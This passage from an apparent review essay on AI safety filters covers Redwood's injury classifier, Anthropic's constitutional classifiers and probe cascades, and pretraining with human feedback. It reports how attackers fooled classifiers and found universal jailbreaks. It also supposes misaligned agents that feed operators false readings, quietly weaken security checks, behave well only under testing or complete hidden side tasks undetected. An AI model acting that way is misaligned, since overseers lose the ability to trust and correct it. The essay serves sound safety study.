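The missed injuries were mostly ambiguous. In one of the final classifier's two misses, a character tells Logan that he "didn't look so good" at their last meeting, which might mean that he was hurt, ill or drunk. The other hints that somebody died in a past life. The researchers judged only one of the four snippets missed by any classifier to be clearly injurious, and the final classifier caught it. The final classifier's failure rate for clear injuries may therefore be well below 0.002%, but two misses are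 too few to tell.

Human error also limits such a test. Two people labelled every snippet, and a third decided the 391 cases (0.39%) where they disagreed. That disagreement rate is more than 100 times the failure rate under study, so the result depends on how people label borderline snippets as well as on the filter.

Even if 0.0022% is exactly right, a deployment of 300 million outputs would contain about 6,600 failures.

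### Failures took twice as long to find

Redwood also measured how long it took a person to find a failure when looking for one. On AXRP, Ziegler linked each measure to a way a deceptive model might misbehave. The model might fail at random, so rarely that nobody would notice in training, and a low failure rate on ordinary prompts is relevant to that danger. Resistance to deliberate attack is relevant if the model instead waits for an input that shows it is no longer in training.

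For the main test, contractors attacked each classifier with the tool over 14 days. Redwood assigned them a classifier each day without telling them which one it was, and timed their work. Other contractors checked that each successful snippet really described an injury. A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the tool. Ziegler and colleagues found these average times per success, with 95% intervals in brackets:

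| | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Adversarial training therefore roughly doubled the time attackers needed to fool the classifier, whether or not they had the tool. The final classifier also caught most of the snippets that had fooled earlier ones. Snippets that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well against its predecessors, which suggests that training had created few new weaknesses.

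The examples also seemed to become milder, although this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier. The worst example against the baseline classifier implied that a character had lost a hand. The worst against the final classifier was a scene in the afterlife where the heroine sees her father smiling, leaving the reader to infer that he is dead.

Deliberate search was still far quicker than random testing. At a failure rate of 0.003%, a reader would have to read about 33,000 accepted sentences to find one failure, which would take about 92 hours at ten seconds per sentence. Contractors with the tool needed 13 minutes to find one against the same classifier. A low failure rate on ordinary prompts therefore gave little protection against people who were looking for failures.

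Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, questioned whether the project had worked. He accepted that the filter had greatly reduced failures on random samples, but he had expected that. He had hoped that breaking the classifier would take many orders of magnitude more effort, so that a person without tools could not do it at all. He argued that several doublings of the effort required might add up to real safety, but that the first doubling is probably the easiest to achieve.

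The numbers support his view. Going from 26 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about twelve more doublings, and the experiment doesn't show that the second doubling would take as little effort as the first.

Ziegler replied that he had also hoped for more, but thought the classifier was quite robust compared with most machine learning models. He guessed that finding a clear failure without tools would take at least several hours, though nobody had tried this on the final classifier. He believed the project had made more progress on attack than on defence. About 4,900 tool-assisted examples were very little training data for a model of that size, and larger models should learn more from each example.

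Nate Thomas, who co-wrote the paper, also had the informal impression that a sentiment classifier from Meta's Dynabench project was substantially less robust than Redwood's. He was comparing Redwood's classifier with a single model built for a different task. His impression supports the claim that Redwood's classifier was good by the standards of the time, but Habryka's complaint was that those standards are far too low.

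### Redwood's retraction

Redwood soon moved closer to Habryka's view. Ziegler, posting under his username, wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) that the original announcement had been too positive in tone and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression. The team had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and had fallen well short. Ziegler thought the project had advanced alignment much less than he had hoped. Habryka later praised the post for its candour and said the project had been reasonable to attempt.

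Two follow-up results explain the change of tone. In the first, the team tested the classifier on tool-assisted rewrites it had not seen in training, with an ordinary 50% threshold instead of the strict one. The classifier labelled more than 99% of the rewrites harmless, although people had labelled about two-thirds of them injurious.

This seems to conflict with the paper, in which the trained classifiers missed very few snippets of the kinds they had trained on. The filter's strict threshold explains the difference. Most of the injurious rewrites must have scored between 0.18% and 50%, high enough for the filter to reject them but too low for the classifier to count them as likely injuries. Training had slightly raised the scores of such snippets, but the classifier had not learned to recognise the injuries in them.

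The second result was a blatant failure. With the rewriting tool, Thomas produced a snippet in which a couple talk quietly among flowers. The next sentence includes "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", and the rest of it is an incongruous list of patrol boats and night-time spying. The classifier gave the snippet a 0.10% chance of being injurious, below the threshold, so the filter would have accepted it. Finding it took about 40 minutes. The final version of the paper includes a close variant with an exploding heart, which took a researcher about an hour to find.

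These examples undermine the finding that the remaining failures were mild. The contractors' examples became milder, but the classifier still had severe failures that they hadn't found. The average time to find a failure also depends on who is looking and what they are looking for. The tool made the contractors only about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, but Ziegler suspected that it helped much more with blatant failures, which required several passes of word substitutions.

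### Borderline examples and too few rounds

Ziegler first traced the problem to the instructions given to the contractors, who had to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious. The easiest way to do that is to write an injury that barely qualifies as one. In a typical example, a woman slits an enemy's throat after several attempts and then tells her companion that "you made it look so damned easy yesterday". The completion only implies that somebody else's throat was slit the day before. Training on hints like this does little to prepare a classifier for explicit injuries such as exploding eyes. Redwood could instead have rewarded the contractors for the most severe injury they could get past the filter.

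The broad definition of injury made this worse. Ziegler said on AXRP that training should have covered a wide set of injuries, while the final test counted only a narrow set of clear ones within it. That would have left a safety margin, because the classifier could misjudge a borderline sentence without the test counting it as a failure. Redwood used the broad definition for both, so every borderline mistake in the test counted as a catastrophe.

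Redwood also retrained the classifier too rarely. The team updated it only once while contractors were collecting rewrites with the tool, and many contractors found a simple trick and used it repeatedly. If the team had collected rewrites in many small batches and retrained after each one, a trick would have stopped working quickly, and the contractors would have had to look for others.

Attack times doubled, but dmz suspected that much of this apparent gain came from the classifier learning to treat the style of the contractors' rewrites as suspicious in itself. Such a classifier would take longer to fool with the same methods but be no safer against a new one. The unchanged failure rate on ordinary prompts and the low scores for the held-out rewrites fit this explanation, but neither proves it. Further rounds could have tested it, because contractors would eventually have had to write snippets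 that looked just like ordinary text.

If this suspicion is right, any model trained against attacks that are too weak can learn to resist them without becoming safe. More training would then improve the measured result but leave the worst failures in place.

### Misunderstanding and competence

Redwood's classifier could also fail because it did not understand a sentence. To see that "It's your only one!" is about an injury, a reader has to connect it with an earlier remark about a hand. A small model may miss the connection however it is trained. A larger one would probably do better, but Ziegler thought that researchers would learn little about alignment from this kind of improvement, since even an aligned model could fail this way.

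Quintin Pope tested the exploding-eyes example on GPT-3, a much larger model. GPT-3 also gave the wrong answer when he asked directly whether the text contained violence or injury, but it found the injury when he asked it to go through the text sentence by sentence. This suggests that some of the failures came from how the model processed the text, not just from what it could understand. But the example had been built to fool a different classifier, so a fair test would use similar tools to attack GPT-3 itself. Pope noted that his method gives a yes-or-no answer, which leaves those tools no continuous score to push down.

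Ziegler wanted future work to focus on catastrophes that require competence. His example was an AI system that breaks into the data centre it runs on and feeds the operators false readings so that everything looks normal. A weak model could hardly do this by accident. Any model capable of it must understand a lot about what it is doing, so it should also be able to learn not to do it. dmz calls this one of the team's core reasons for optimism about alignment.

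The injury task could have come closer to this if only vivid descriptions of an injury had counted as failures and the final product had been a fine-tuned generator instead of a filter. A model too weak to write a coherent description would then almost never fail, and any failure would show that the model could describe an injury.

The argument is reasonable, but a model that can avoid a catastrophe won't necessarily do so. Training can correct only the failures that somebody finds, and a competent model may be better at behaving well when it is being tested. A filter also has to recognise catastrophes that another model produces. If that model is more capable than the filter, there is still a serious danger that the filter will misunderstand its output.

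A capable system can also cause a catastrophe by accident. An AI agent with access to a company's servers might delete the only copy of the company's records because it mistook them for a backup. The agent needs skill to get that far, but the failure is a misunderstanding. Reducing such accidents matters in any high-stakes deployment, even if it teaches researchers little about models that cause harm competently.

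Redwood did not repeat the experiment with these changes, because a new task and a trained generator would have required starting almost from scratch. It turned to simpler tasks in which a program can check every output, which makes each round of attack and retraining much faster. The team wanted to find out whether training on weak attacks protects against strong ones, how often a model needs retraining, and whether simple forms of relaxed adversarial training work. Ziegler did not think the injury project showed that adversarial training cannot work, because the team's own mistakes could explain the weak results.

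## What have filters on deployed models achieved since?

Anthropic and OpenAI now run filters on their public models, mainly to stop people from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. The filters stop most of the attacks in published tests and now take little compute to run, but some still block many harmless requests. Because the tests measure resistance to people who want a harmful answer, their results can't be compared with the failure rate on ordinary prompts that Redwood measured in its injury experiment.

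The filters mainly target the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field. Someone without training who wants to make a chemical weapon needs detailed, correct answers to many questions, so one lucky answer is much less useful to them than a method that usually works.

### From written rules to training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of Anthropic's systems. The developers begin with a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include explaining high-school chemistry.

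A language model without safety training then writes questions in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Other models remove accidental refusals, translate and paraphrase the examples, and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. An automated attacker adds new jailbreak attempts, and contractors supply ordinary harmless text.

Most of the labels here follow from the rules, whereas Redwood had to pay people to label its snippets. Developers can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new data. They also need the list of allowed content, because without it the classifiers refuse too many harmless requests.

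### Checking a reply while the model writes it

The system uses two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the prompt and can block it before the model replies. The output classifier scores the reply after every token and stops it as soon as a score passes a threshold. Users see the text as the model produces it, so the output classifier has to estimate from the first few tokens how likely the whole reply is to be harmful.

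Let s₁, s₂, … be the classifier's scores after each token. During training, its prediction after token t is

p_t = (1 − ω) s_t + ω max(s₁, …, s_t),

where ω rises gradually from 0 to 1. The maximum matches the way the filter works in use, since one high score ends the reply and later low scores can't bring it back. But the maximum corrects only the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable, so Sharma and colleagues start with the separate scores.

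Redwood's filter could discard a quarter of all harmless completions because the system generated a new completion after each rejection. Deployed filters usually stop the response or refuse the request, so the same rate would leave a quarter of harmless requests unanswered. They therefore need looser thresholds, which let more harmful text through.

Resampling would also help attackers. Suppose every reply to a prompt is harmful and the filter has an independent 1% chance of missing each one. A system that samples once lets a harmful reply through 1% of the time, but one that resamples whenever the filter flags a reply, up to 100 samples in total, lets one through 63% of the time. If the system stops at the first flagged reply, the attacker has to try again, and repeated flags can alert the developer.

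### Results of the first system

Anthropic first tested a very strict prototype filter. It invited 405 people to attack the system, and 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to find one method that drew detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a method that drew answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. One method seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the output. The prototype was far too strict for real use, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

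Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and a much longer list of harmless content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the same work, adds the exact rate of successful attacks:

| Measure | Without classifiers | With classifiers | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 86% | 4.4% | Synthetic attack prompts |
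| Refusals | Baseline | 0.38 points higher | 5,000 ordinary conversations |
| Computation | Baseline | 23.7% higher | Cost of running the model alone |

The extra refusals amounted to about 19 conversations in 5,000, few enough to be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

The 86% is high partly because the researchers kept only attack prompts that worked on a model without safety training. On a sample of prompts from the human attackers, a model with ordinary safety training but no classifiers gave a harmful answer about 14% of the time. The prototype classifiers cut this to 0.5%. The two tests also used different grading rules. An attack success rate depends on the choice of attacks and doesn't measure how often a model fails on ordinary traffic.

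We would need to know how common attacks are to convert the attack success rate into an overall failure rate. Suppose that one query in 100,000 is an attack like those in the synthetic set. A billion queries would then contain 10,000 attacks, of which 8,600 would succeed without the classifiers and 440 with them. The overall failure rate from these attacks would fall from 8.6 to 0.44 per million queries. But the share of attacks is invented, and real attackers would switch to the methods that still worked.

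Anthropic also let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants who got past at least one of eight questions together spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four people got past all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack because participants received automatic feedback on the answers they got and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. Even so, the result shows that the prototype's clean record could prove little about a different system.

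### Cheap checks before expensive ones

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the prompt, since a reply can look harmless by itself. This "exchange classifier" took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair. To reduce this, they added a lightweight first stage that checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this kind of cascade to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, whose first layer used little compute and quickly discarded most candidates.

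If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of all exchanges, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂.

In the first version of the cascade, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. With the second stage's compute, c₂, set to 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so any further large reduction had to come from there.

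Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced it with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that the guarded model computes internally as it writes. The probe adds very little computation because the model already computes these numbers. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

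The final system passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where it combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. In tests on past attacks, combining the probe and classifier worked better than using either alone, probably because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two language-model classifiers.

A cascade can catch only what its first stage passes on. If the first stage passes on 99% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 99% of those, the system catches about 98%. The first stage therefore has to flag exchanges readily, and it can do so because a flag doesn't lead directly to a refusal. In the final system, fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that reached the second stage would have ended in a refusal.

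OpenAI also uses a two-stage filter for biology. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage checks only whether a conversation is about biology, while Anthropic's checks for signs of an attack.

### Results of the successor

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" that human attackers found. An attack counted as one if it answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

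| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production queries refused | Added computation (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

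The gain in security is less certain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which was not a universal jailbreak. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The newer systems are probably better than the older pair, but these counts are too small to rank the newer systems. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between tests. Determined attackers have still found failures, including universal jailbreaks that outside experts found in the first cascade with automated tools and substantial effort.

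The 0.05% refusal rate is the share of all queries that the filter flagged while running in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic's summary calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries and an 87% drop from the original system. The 87% is relative to the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points, which came from a different sample and measured the increase in refusals over an unguarded model. The older pair in the table is a closer comparison. It refused 0.073% of production queries, which makes the drop about a third.

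Even a filter that wrongly flags only 0.05% of queries would raise 500,000 false alarms in a billion queries. If 1,000 of the billion were real attempts to get dangerous help and the filter caught every one, 99.8% of its alarms would still be false.

### The cost of wrong refusals in 2026

Anthropic accepted far more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched it with almost all biology queries blocked rather than delay it by weeks or months while the classifiers improved. It later rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related blocks, justified or not, by about 85% in its tests. The filter still blocks some work that professional biologists need, such as virology and toxicology.

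Biology requests are difficult to filter because the same request can serve a good or a bad purpose. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. A classifier that reads only the conversation may be unable to tell who is asking or why.

When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model usually answers instead. This is a little like drawing another sample in Redwood's setup, because a harmless user still gets a reply. But safety depends on the weaker model being unable or unwilling to give much dangerous help.

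The newer Fable 5.1 uses a probe and a classifier to guard against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the filter fired consistently in every test of cyber ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as its weaker substitute, Claude Opus 4.8. One group of outside testers tried to get past the filter for about 74 hours, using more than 6,500 requests. They found no universal jailbreak and did not obtain a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic concludes that breaking its cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". Anthropic set a wide safety margin, so the filter still blocks some harmless work.

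Hiding safeguards can also reduce false alarms. Fable 5 originally had hidden safeguards against some uses in AI development. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to get right because people can probe them for weaknesses, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. After criticism, the company made the safeguards visible. It told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

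Better training of the model itself can also reduce wrong refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. This result is about the model's own answers, so it is not evidence about filters.

### Why narrow harms are easier

Weapons filters have advantages that other filters may lack. Developers can list the forbidden content, generate as many examples as they need, and grade an answer by checking it for particular facts. Anthropic described the filters it introduced in May 2025 as blocking "a narrow class of harmful information". Most users never need that information, so a wide safety margin affects them little.

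Making a weapon also takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues give a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is only 0.6%, compared with 60% for a harm that takes one step. An imperfect filter can therefore greatly reduce the risk from a long project, but it helps much less in Redwood's high-stakes setting. A long project also gives the developer time to notice it. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards plan, for example, includes more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks offline.

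Sharma and colleagues suggest that new rules could extend their method to misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, but they tested it only against people misusing a model. A misaligned AI agent might quietly weaken a security check while doing ordinary programming work. The same edit could be a sensible repair in one project and sabotage in another, so a written list of rules could hardly separate the two. If a language model generated the training examples, they might be mostly obvious sabotage, and the classifier could then miss subtler cases, much as Redwood's classifier missed injuries unlike those in its training data.

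The results of Fable 5.1's cyber tests depend heavily on what Anthropic's policy allows. Outside testers reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic judged that they consisted of permitted requests. If permitted requests can combine to cause harm, they pose the same problem as Christiano's gradual harm, in which every step passes the test. Monitoring may also become harder as models improve. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, was among the most capable models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection.

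## Does feedback during pretraining lower the failure rate?

Developers could use human judgements during pretraining, so that the model learns from the start which parts of its training text to avoid imitating. A filter, by contrast, rejects bad outputs after the model has learned to produce them. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested pretraining with feedback on small models. Its best method cut the average toxicity score about 13-fold with little loss of ability. The method clearly made common faults rarer, but the experiments were far too small to detect failures as rare as one in a million.

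### Five ways to use the scores

In pretraining with human feedback, an automatic scorer first rates each sentence or line of code in the training text. The human feedback is indirect, since the scorer may be a classifier trained on people's ratings or a program that checks rules people wrote.

Let s₁, …, s_n be the segments of a document, R(s_i) the reward for segment s_i, and π(s_i) the probability that the model gives the segment after reading everything before it. Ordinary pretraining maximises

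Σ log π(s_i),

so the model gains as much from predicting an insult as from predicting a recipe. Korbak and colleagues compared five alternatives.

Training on filtered data drops every document whose average reward is not above a threshold t:

Σ log π(s_i) if the average of R(s_i) is above t, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers kept roughly the best quarter of the documents and trained the model on them about four times, so the total amount of training stayed the same. The model learned nothing from the discarded documents, even the useful parts.

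Conditional training keeps all the text but puts a tag g_i in front of each segment. The tag is "good" if R(s_i) is at least t and "bad" otherwise. The model learns to predict tags and text together:

log π(g₁, s₁, …, g_n, s_n).

Unlikelihood training rewards the model for predicting good segments and penalises it for predicting the tokens of bad ones:

Σ log π(s_i) over good segments + w Σ log(1 − π(token)) over the tokens of bad segments,

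where w is the weight of the penalty. The push against a bad token is proportional to the token's current probability, so it fades as the token becomes rarer, much as the training signal does in reinforcement learning.

Reward-weighted regression trains on everything but gives better segments more weight:

Σ exp(R(s_i)/η) log π(s_i),

where a smaller η makes the differences in weight larger. In the toxicity experiment, rewards ran from −1 to 0 and η was 1. The most toxic sentence possible therefore kept 37% of the weight of a harmless one, and the model still learned to imitate it.

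Advantage-weighted regression compares each segment's reward with a prediction. While reading a segment, the model estimates at each token what reward the segment will get. Call this estimate V. The advantage A = R(s_i) − V is positive if the segment turns out better than predicted. Training maximises

w Σ exp(A/η) log π(token) − (1 − w) Σ (V − R(s_i))²,

with both sums over all tokens. The first term gives more weight to text that beats the prediction, and the second makes the predictions more accurate. Here w sets the balance between the two.

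### Conditional training on one sentence

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "You're an idiot and everyone knows it", and the scorer gives it a toxicity score of 0.97, meaning a 97% chance of being toxic. Its reward is the negative of that score, −0.97. In the toxicity experiment, a sentence needed a score of about 0.00056 or less to get the good tag, so this one gets the bad tag. If the next sentence is "The meeting starts at nine" and scores 0.0004, it gets the good tag. The tags are part of the training text, so the model learns what kind of sentence tends to follow each one.

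To generate text, the software starts with the good tag and samples as usual. In the toxicity and personal-information experiments, it also set the probability of both tags to zero after that first tag, to keep tags out of the output.

The effect on the insult follows from Bayes' rule:

π(s | good) = π(s) × π(good | s) / π(good).

Only about the safest 5% of sentences got the good tag. If the model has learned a 1 in 1,000 probability that the insult has that tag, starting from the good tag multiplies the insult's probability by 0.001/0.05, a 50-fold reduction. For a millionfold reduction, the learned probability would have to be as low as 1 in 20 million.

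Conditional training therefore resembles building a filter into the model. A model that had learned the tags perfectly would write like the training text that the scorer accepts, and its failure rate for one tagged sentence would be F = b × m / A. This is the formula for Redwood's filter, but applied to the training text. Here b is the share of failures in that text, m is the share of those failures with the good tag, and A is the share of all text with the good tag. If b is 1%, m is 0.1% and A is 5%, F is 1 in 5,000. More training can bring a model closer to this rate, but only a better scorer or different text can lower it.

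### What the experiments found

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens. They chose three tasks:

| Task | Scorer | Misalignment score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid toxic text | Detoxify, a classifier of toxic comments | Probability that the text is toxic |
| Avoid personal information | Scrubadub, which looks for names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details | Items found per character |
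| Follow Python's style guide | pycodestyle, a program that checks the rules | Violations per character |

For the main results, each model generated 4,096 short texts without a prompt, and the scorer that had supplied the training rewards also rated these texts. The average toxicity score ended at 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 for conditional training.

The researchers measured ability partly by how closely a model's predictions matched those of the much larger GPT-3. They also fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-information models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests:

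| Method | Effect on misalignment scores | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | Baseline | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | Large reduction on all three tasks | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtered data | Best or second best on every task | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | Large on toxicity, slight on the others | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Slight | 58.2 | 70.1 |
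| Advantage-weighted regression | Slight | 66.0 | 72.7 |

Conditional training had the best overall balance. Filtering reduced style violations more, but on personal information and Python it moved the models further from GPT-3 than any other method. Conditional training did less well on HumanEval, which tests whether generated programs work. Ordinary pretraining beat most of the alternatives on that test, and only filtering matched it when the models had 100 attempts at each problem. Conditional training produced somewhat less varied text than ordinary pretraining, but the text did not collapse into repetition.

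### Ten rounds of automated attack

The researchers also searched for prompts that led to bad outputs. They began with a pool of prompts written by people and scored each prompt by the average misalignment of 512 responses. They then sampled four prompts, favouring those with high scores, and used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, to write more like them. Each round added 20 prompts to the pool. A trial lasted ten rounds, and the researchers ran ten trials for each model and task.

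Averaged over the pool, conditional training beat ordinary pretraining by up to a factor of ten on toxicity and personal information. But scores kept rising from round to round for every method and had not clearly leveled off after ten. Korbak and colleagues conclude that their models are not safe in all settings.

The most effective prompts they list give a more mixed picture. These are the average scores of the responses to the single worst prompt:

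| Task | Ordinary pretraining | Conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal information | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Python style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

Conditional training did worse on two of the three tasks. The Python result is weak evidence, because the score covered the prompt as well as the response and the worst prompt was itself badly formatted. The result on personal information is stronger evidence. The prompt was a list of five placeholder email addresses, and a score of 0.058 is about one item every 17 characters, so the responses were probably almost entirely more addresses. A strong pattern in the prompt seems to have overridden the good tag.

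Even the sixfold improvement on toxicity leaves a high elicitation probability. If most responses score close to 0 or 1, an average of 0.16 means about one response in six was toxic. The prompt was just the beginning of an insult, which any user could type. Unlikelihood training did far better on toxicity, with a worst score of 0.008, but it was the least robust method on personal information.

### Feedback from the start or only at the end

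To compare feedback throughout training with feedback added late, the researchers took ordinary models that were 50% or 90% through training and used feedback for the rest. Conditional training from the start gave lower misalignment scores than any of the late versions on all three tasks. On personal information, the average score was 0.0013 with feedback throughout, 0.0018 with feedback for the last half and 0.0023 with feedback for the last tenth. The models with late feedback were also easier to attack. On the same task, ten rounds of attack raised the score of the model with feedback throughout only to the level that the late version reached after one round.

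In a post with the same title as the paper, Korbak, Bowman and Perez (2023) propose an explanation they call the Fresh Start Hypothesis, which is that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour. They cite evidence that language models tend to retain their training data while learning new tasks, and that larger models retain more. If so, bad behaviour learned in pretraining could become harder to remove as models grow. They admit that they lack strong evidence. Fine-tuning against bad outputs trains a model to forget them, which the studies of forgetting did not do.

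The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of early feedback, because the models that got feedback earlier also got more of it. A model with feedback throughout training was trained on ten times as much scored text as one with feedback for only the last tenth. A fairer test would give two models the same amount of feedback, one early and one late. Late conditional training also added two unfamiliar tags to a trained model, which made the model noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens, about a third of the shorter fine-tuning run.

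The paper also reports no comparison with reinforcement learning, which the researchers tried but left out because it was not competitive with their other fine-tuning methods. On the other hand, even the last tenth of pretraining is far more than the 0.1% to 1.6% of the pretraining budget used in the fine-tuning runs the paper cites, so late feedback may be at a larger disadvantage in practice. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) later found that starting earlier is not always better, but its models had been trained only on safe text before the interventions began and so had little bad behaviour to unlearn.

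### Do falling scores solve the high-stakes problem?

The misalignment score under conditional training fell throughout the run, and Korbak, Bowman and Perez thought that more data would lower it further. They therefore hypothesized that the method could help with high-stakes alignment, either in place of rejection sampling with an adversarially trained classifier or alongside it.

Feedback during pretraining could lower the failure rate because the training text already contains examples of failures, whereas reinforcement learning can directly punish a failure only when the model produces one. At 25 tokens per sentence, 3.32 billion tokens contain about 130 million sentences. A kind of bad sentence that makes up one in a million of them would appear about 130 times, tagged as bad each time. This advantage applies only to failures that people have already written down. Web text contains many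 threats, for example, but few records of an AI agent quietly disabling a company's backups.

However, the falling curve is weak evidence about rare failures because it shows an average classifier score. An average of 0.0011 could mean that every output scores 0.0011, or that one output in 900 scores 1 and the rest score 0. At most 0.22% of outputs can score 0.5 or more, since a larger share would push the average above 0.0011, but the average is almost no help in estimating how many of those outputs are severe. If a model stops producing common insults but still makes a credible death threat once in a million outputs, the threats add only 0.000001 to the average.

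Korbak and colleagues also examined the worst outputs by plotting the distribution of scores in 10,240 samples and the expected highest score in 25 samples. Conditional training again brought large improvements, which counts in its favour because the gain extended beyond typical outputs. But 10,240 samples have only about a 1% chance of containing a one-in-a-million failure.

The researchers' sampling method also hides some rare outputs. At each step, they sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. A bad word with a 1-in-1,000 chance would usually fall outside this group and never appear in the test. A developer who uses the same cut-off in deployment gets the same protection, but anyone who samples without it could still see the word.

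#### The scorer's own mistakes

Detoxify gives even harmless text a small toxicity score. About 95% of the training sentences scored above the threshold of 0.00056, and most of them were surely harmless. The final average of 0.0011 is only about twice that threshold, so much of it may be background noise from the classifier. The comparison is rough, because the researchers scored single sentences in training but whole samples in the test. Still, the true share of toxic samples could be as low as 1 in 10,000 if harmless samples scored 0.001 on average, or about 1 in 1,700 if they scored 0.0005, and we can't tell from the final average alone which is closer.

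Other work on toxicity supports this worry. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) compared human ratings with those of Perspective API, another toxicity classifier. On average, human ratings rose with the classifier's scores, and people agreed that the treated models were less toxic. But the two differed substantially on outputs that the classifier still scored as highly toxic after treatment. It was unclear whether lowering the classifier's score further would reduce toxicity as people judge it.

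The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the scorer rates a harmful sentence as safe, conditional training teaches the model to produce such sentences after the good tag, and they then count as successes in the test. The Python task largely avoids both problems because a program can check the style rules directly, but few catastrophic outputs are so easy to define.

#### How slow a power law can be

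Korbak, Bowman and Perez describe the shape of the curves as "power-law-like" but give no exponent. If the score is proportional to n^(−k) after n tokens, reducing it tenfold takes 10^(1/k) times as much data. The result depends heavily on k. The table shows what it would take to lower an average of 0.0011 to one in a million, starting from 3.32 billion tokens, for three invented values of k:

| Exponent k | Extra data for a tenfold reduction | Tokens needed to reach one in a million |
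|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 3.7 trillion |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 4,000 trillion |
| 0.3 | About 2,000 times | 46 million trillion |

A large developer could reach the goal if the exponent is 1, but if it is 0.3, even a tenfold reduction would take about 7 trillion tokens, and the full reduction would be impossible.

These figures assume that the curve stays straight on a logarithmic plot far beyond the data, which it can't do if the scorer's noise sets a floor. Suppose the average score is 0.0011, of which harmless text contributes 0.0006 and only the other 0.0005 follows the power law. With k at 0.3, 2,000 times more data would lower the average to about 0.00065. The curve would flatten even if the true failure rate were still falling. The score could also fall steadily while failures that the scorer misses stay as common as before.

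To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to train models on different amounts of data and count the failures that careful human judges find in very large samples. In the 2023 experiments, more training lowered an automatic score over a single run of a small model. This result makes the high-stakes suggestion plausible, but it doesn't come close to showing that catastrophic outputs become rarer at the same pace.

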